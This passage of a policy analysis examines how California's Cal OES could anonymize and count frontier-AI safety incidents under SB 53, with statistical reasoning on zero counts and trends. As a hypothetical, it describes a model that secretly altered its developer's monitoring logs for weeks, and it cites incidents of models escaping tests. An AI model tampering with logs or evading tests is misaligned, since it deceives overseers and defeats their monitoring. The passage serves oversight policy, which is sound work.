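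The timing of the Cal OES report will matter less to assessors if they learn of an incident from another source first. The UN panel's 2027 report will be its first annual report that can cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and the panel will have the public accounts from August 2026 whether or not Cal OES mentions the event.

### Five companies and one incident

The California State Assembly background paper for the August hearing lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as the leading developers of frontier AI. Adding Meta makes five, and others may cross the computing threshold, but the group is small enough that a single detail can identify a company.

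Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to review its software. In March, the company discovers that the model has been altering the logs its staff rely on, concludes that this materially increases catastrophic risk, and reports the deception to Cal OES. The company stops using the model and delays a product launch. The table shows three ways Cal OES might describe the case.

| Entry in the annual report | Who could guess the company | What a scientist would learn |
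|---|---|---|
| "In March, a developer found that a model reviewing its software had altered monitoring logs for three weeks. It withdrew the model and delayed a launch." | Anyone who knows which company delayed a launch that spring | How the model deceived its developer, for how long, and what the developer did |
| "A developer found that a model it used internally had altered monitoring logs." | Probably rivals and former employees, and reporters who ask them | How the model deceived its developer |
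| "One incident of deception, associated with internal use." | Perhaps nobody | That it happened |

The first entry effectively breaks the duty to anonymize. The third is safe but has almost no scientific use, because a researcher could not find out which safeguard had failed or look for the same problem elsewhere. The middle version is probably the best Cal OES could do, but even that might identify the company if only one of the five was known to rely on logs of that kind.

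Hiding the model's name also prevents researchers from linking the incident to published evaluations. Companies publish evaluations of many of their models, and a scientist who knew which model had deceived its developer could check whether those tests had given any warning.

Statistical agencies often deal with this problem by withholding any figure that counts fewer than, say, five cases. If Cal OES did the same, it might have to withhold every figure in its first table. It could instead combine several years, but the figures would then be out of date by the time anyone could use them.

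The narrow definition of an incident makes the problem worse by keeping the number of reports small. If companies had to report every loss of control that reached an outside system, Cal OES might receive dozens of reports a year, and it could publish how many involved stolen credentials or misconfigured tests without identifying a company. Newsom's experts wanted wider reporting for safety, but it would also make anonymous figures more informative. Several companies would need to have incidents to report, because a table made up almost entirely of one company's failures would still identify it.

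A developer can avoid the problem by publishing its own account and confirming which entry it matches.

### What a count of zero would show

The first annual report may well count no incidents, since Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Newsom's administration could report no incidents in January without contradicting this press release, because the two use different definitions.

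A count of zero would be most informative for incidents in which a model deceives its developer, since the public usually hears of the harm in the other three kinds of incident anyway. But the company decides whether a deception is serious enough to report.

A count of zero in the annual report would be weak evidence even about events that meet the definition. Suppose that λ such incidents happen in an average year, and that each has a probability p of reaching the report, which requires the company to notice the incident, decide that it qualifies and report it, and Cal OES to review it in time. If incidents are independent, the number in the report follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with an average of λp. The probability of a zero is then e^(−λp), which falls below 5 percent only when λp is greater than about 3.

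If half of all qualifying incidents reached the report, a count of zero would therefore be consistent with as many as six a year. If only one in five did, it would be consistent with as many as 15. Nobody outside the state and the companies knows the actual share, p. A zero is even weaker evidence because omissions are unlikely to be independent, since a company that misreads the definition will leave out all its cases and not a random half of them.

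If Cal OES reports zero incidents, it could make that figure more useful by also stating how many reports it received, how many it rejected and on what grounds. Assessors could learn a good deal about the law, and something about the models, from an entry such as "No incidents; 14 reports reviewed, 9 of which described losses of control without injury." The section on the annual report does not require these details, but it does not prohibit them as long as the grounds do not reveal a secret or a weakness.

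Cal OES must produce a report every year, even if it has reviewed no incidents, though in that case it might think it had nothing to produce. An empty entry in the state's register would therefore show only that the agency had filed no report, not that it had reviewed no incidents.

### Counts, categories and trends

If there are incidents to count, Cal OES could use the items that every report must include to publish the number of incidents under each of the four clauses, the number in each quarter and the share associated with internal use. That share would be the most valuable to assessors, but it could also be the hardest to publish. Splitting the four kinds of incident by internal use makes a table of eight cells, and with three incidents at least five of them would be empty.

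Even one reported deception incident would let assessors write in an international report that a frontier developer had told a public authority, under a legal duty, that its model had deceived the company in a way that increased catastrophic risk. That would be stronger evidence than a rumour and harder to dismiss than a laboratory demonstration, although readers could not check the company's account themselves.

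Trends would take much longer to emerge. Suppose the report counted one incident for 2026 and three for 2027. If the true rate had not changed, each of the four incidents would be equally likely to fall in either year, and there would be a 31 percent chance that at least three fell in 2027. The count would have to rise from one to seven before the chance of such an uneven split fell below 5 percent. A rise of that size could also have other causes, such as better monitoring or more companies above the threshold.

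Changes to the law could also make the yearly counts harder to compare. If legislators added losses of control to the definition of an incident during 2027, the next count might jump without any model becoming more dangerous. The Department of Technology's yearly review could eventually lead to a change in which companies the law covers. Assessors could compare one year with the next only if Cal OES reported the old and new categories separately.

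Assessors could not turn the incident counts into rates. Three incidents would be alarming if five companies had each run a few tests, but might be reassuring if models had worked unsupervised for millions of hours. SB 53 does not require developers to tell Cal OES how much they use their models, so the agency may not have that figure. It could at least state how many developers had filed an incident report or an internal-use risk summary during the year, which would show roughly how many companies the totals describe.
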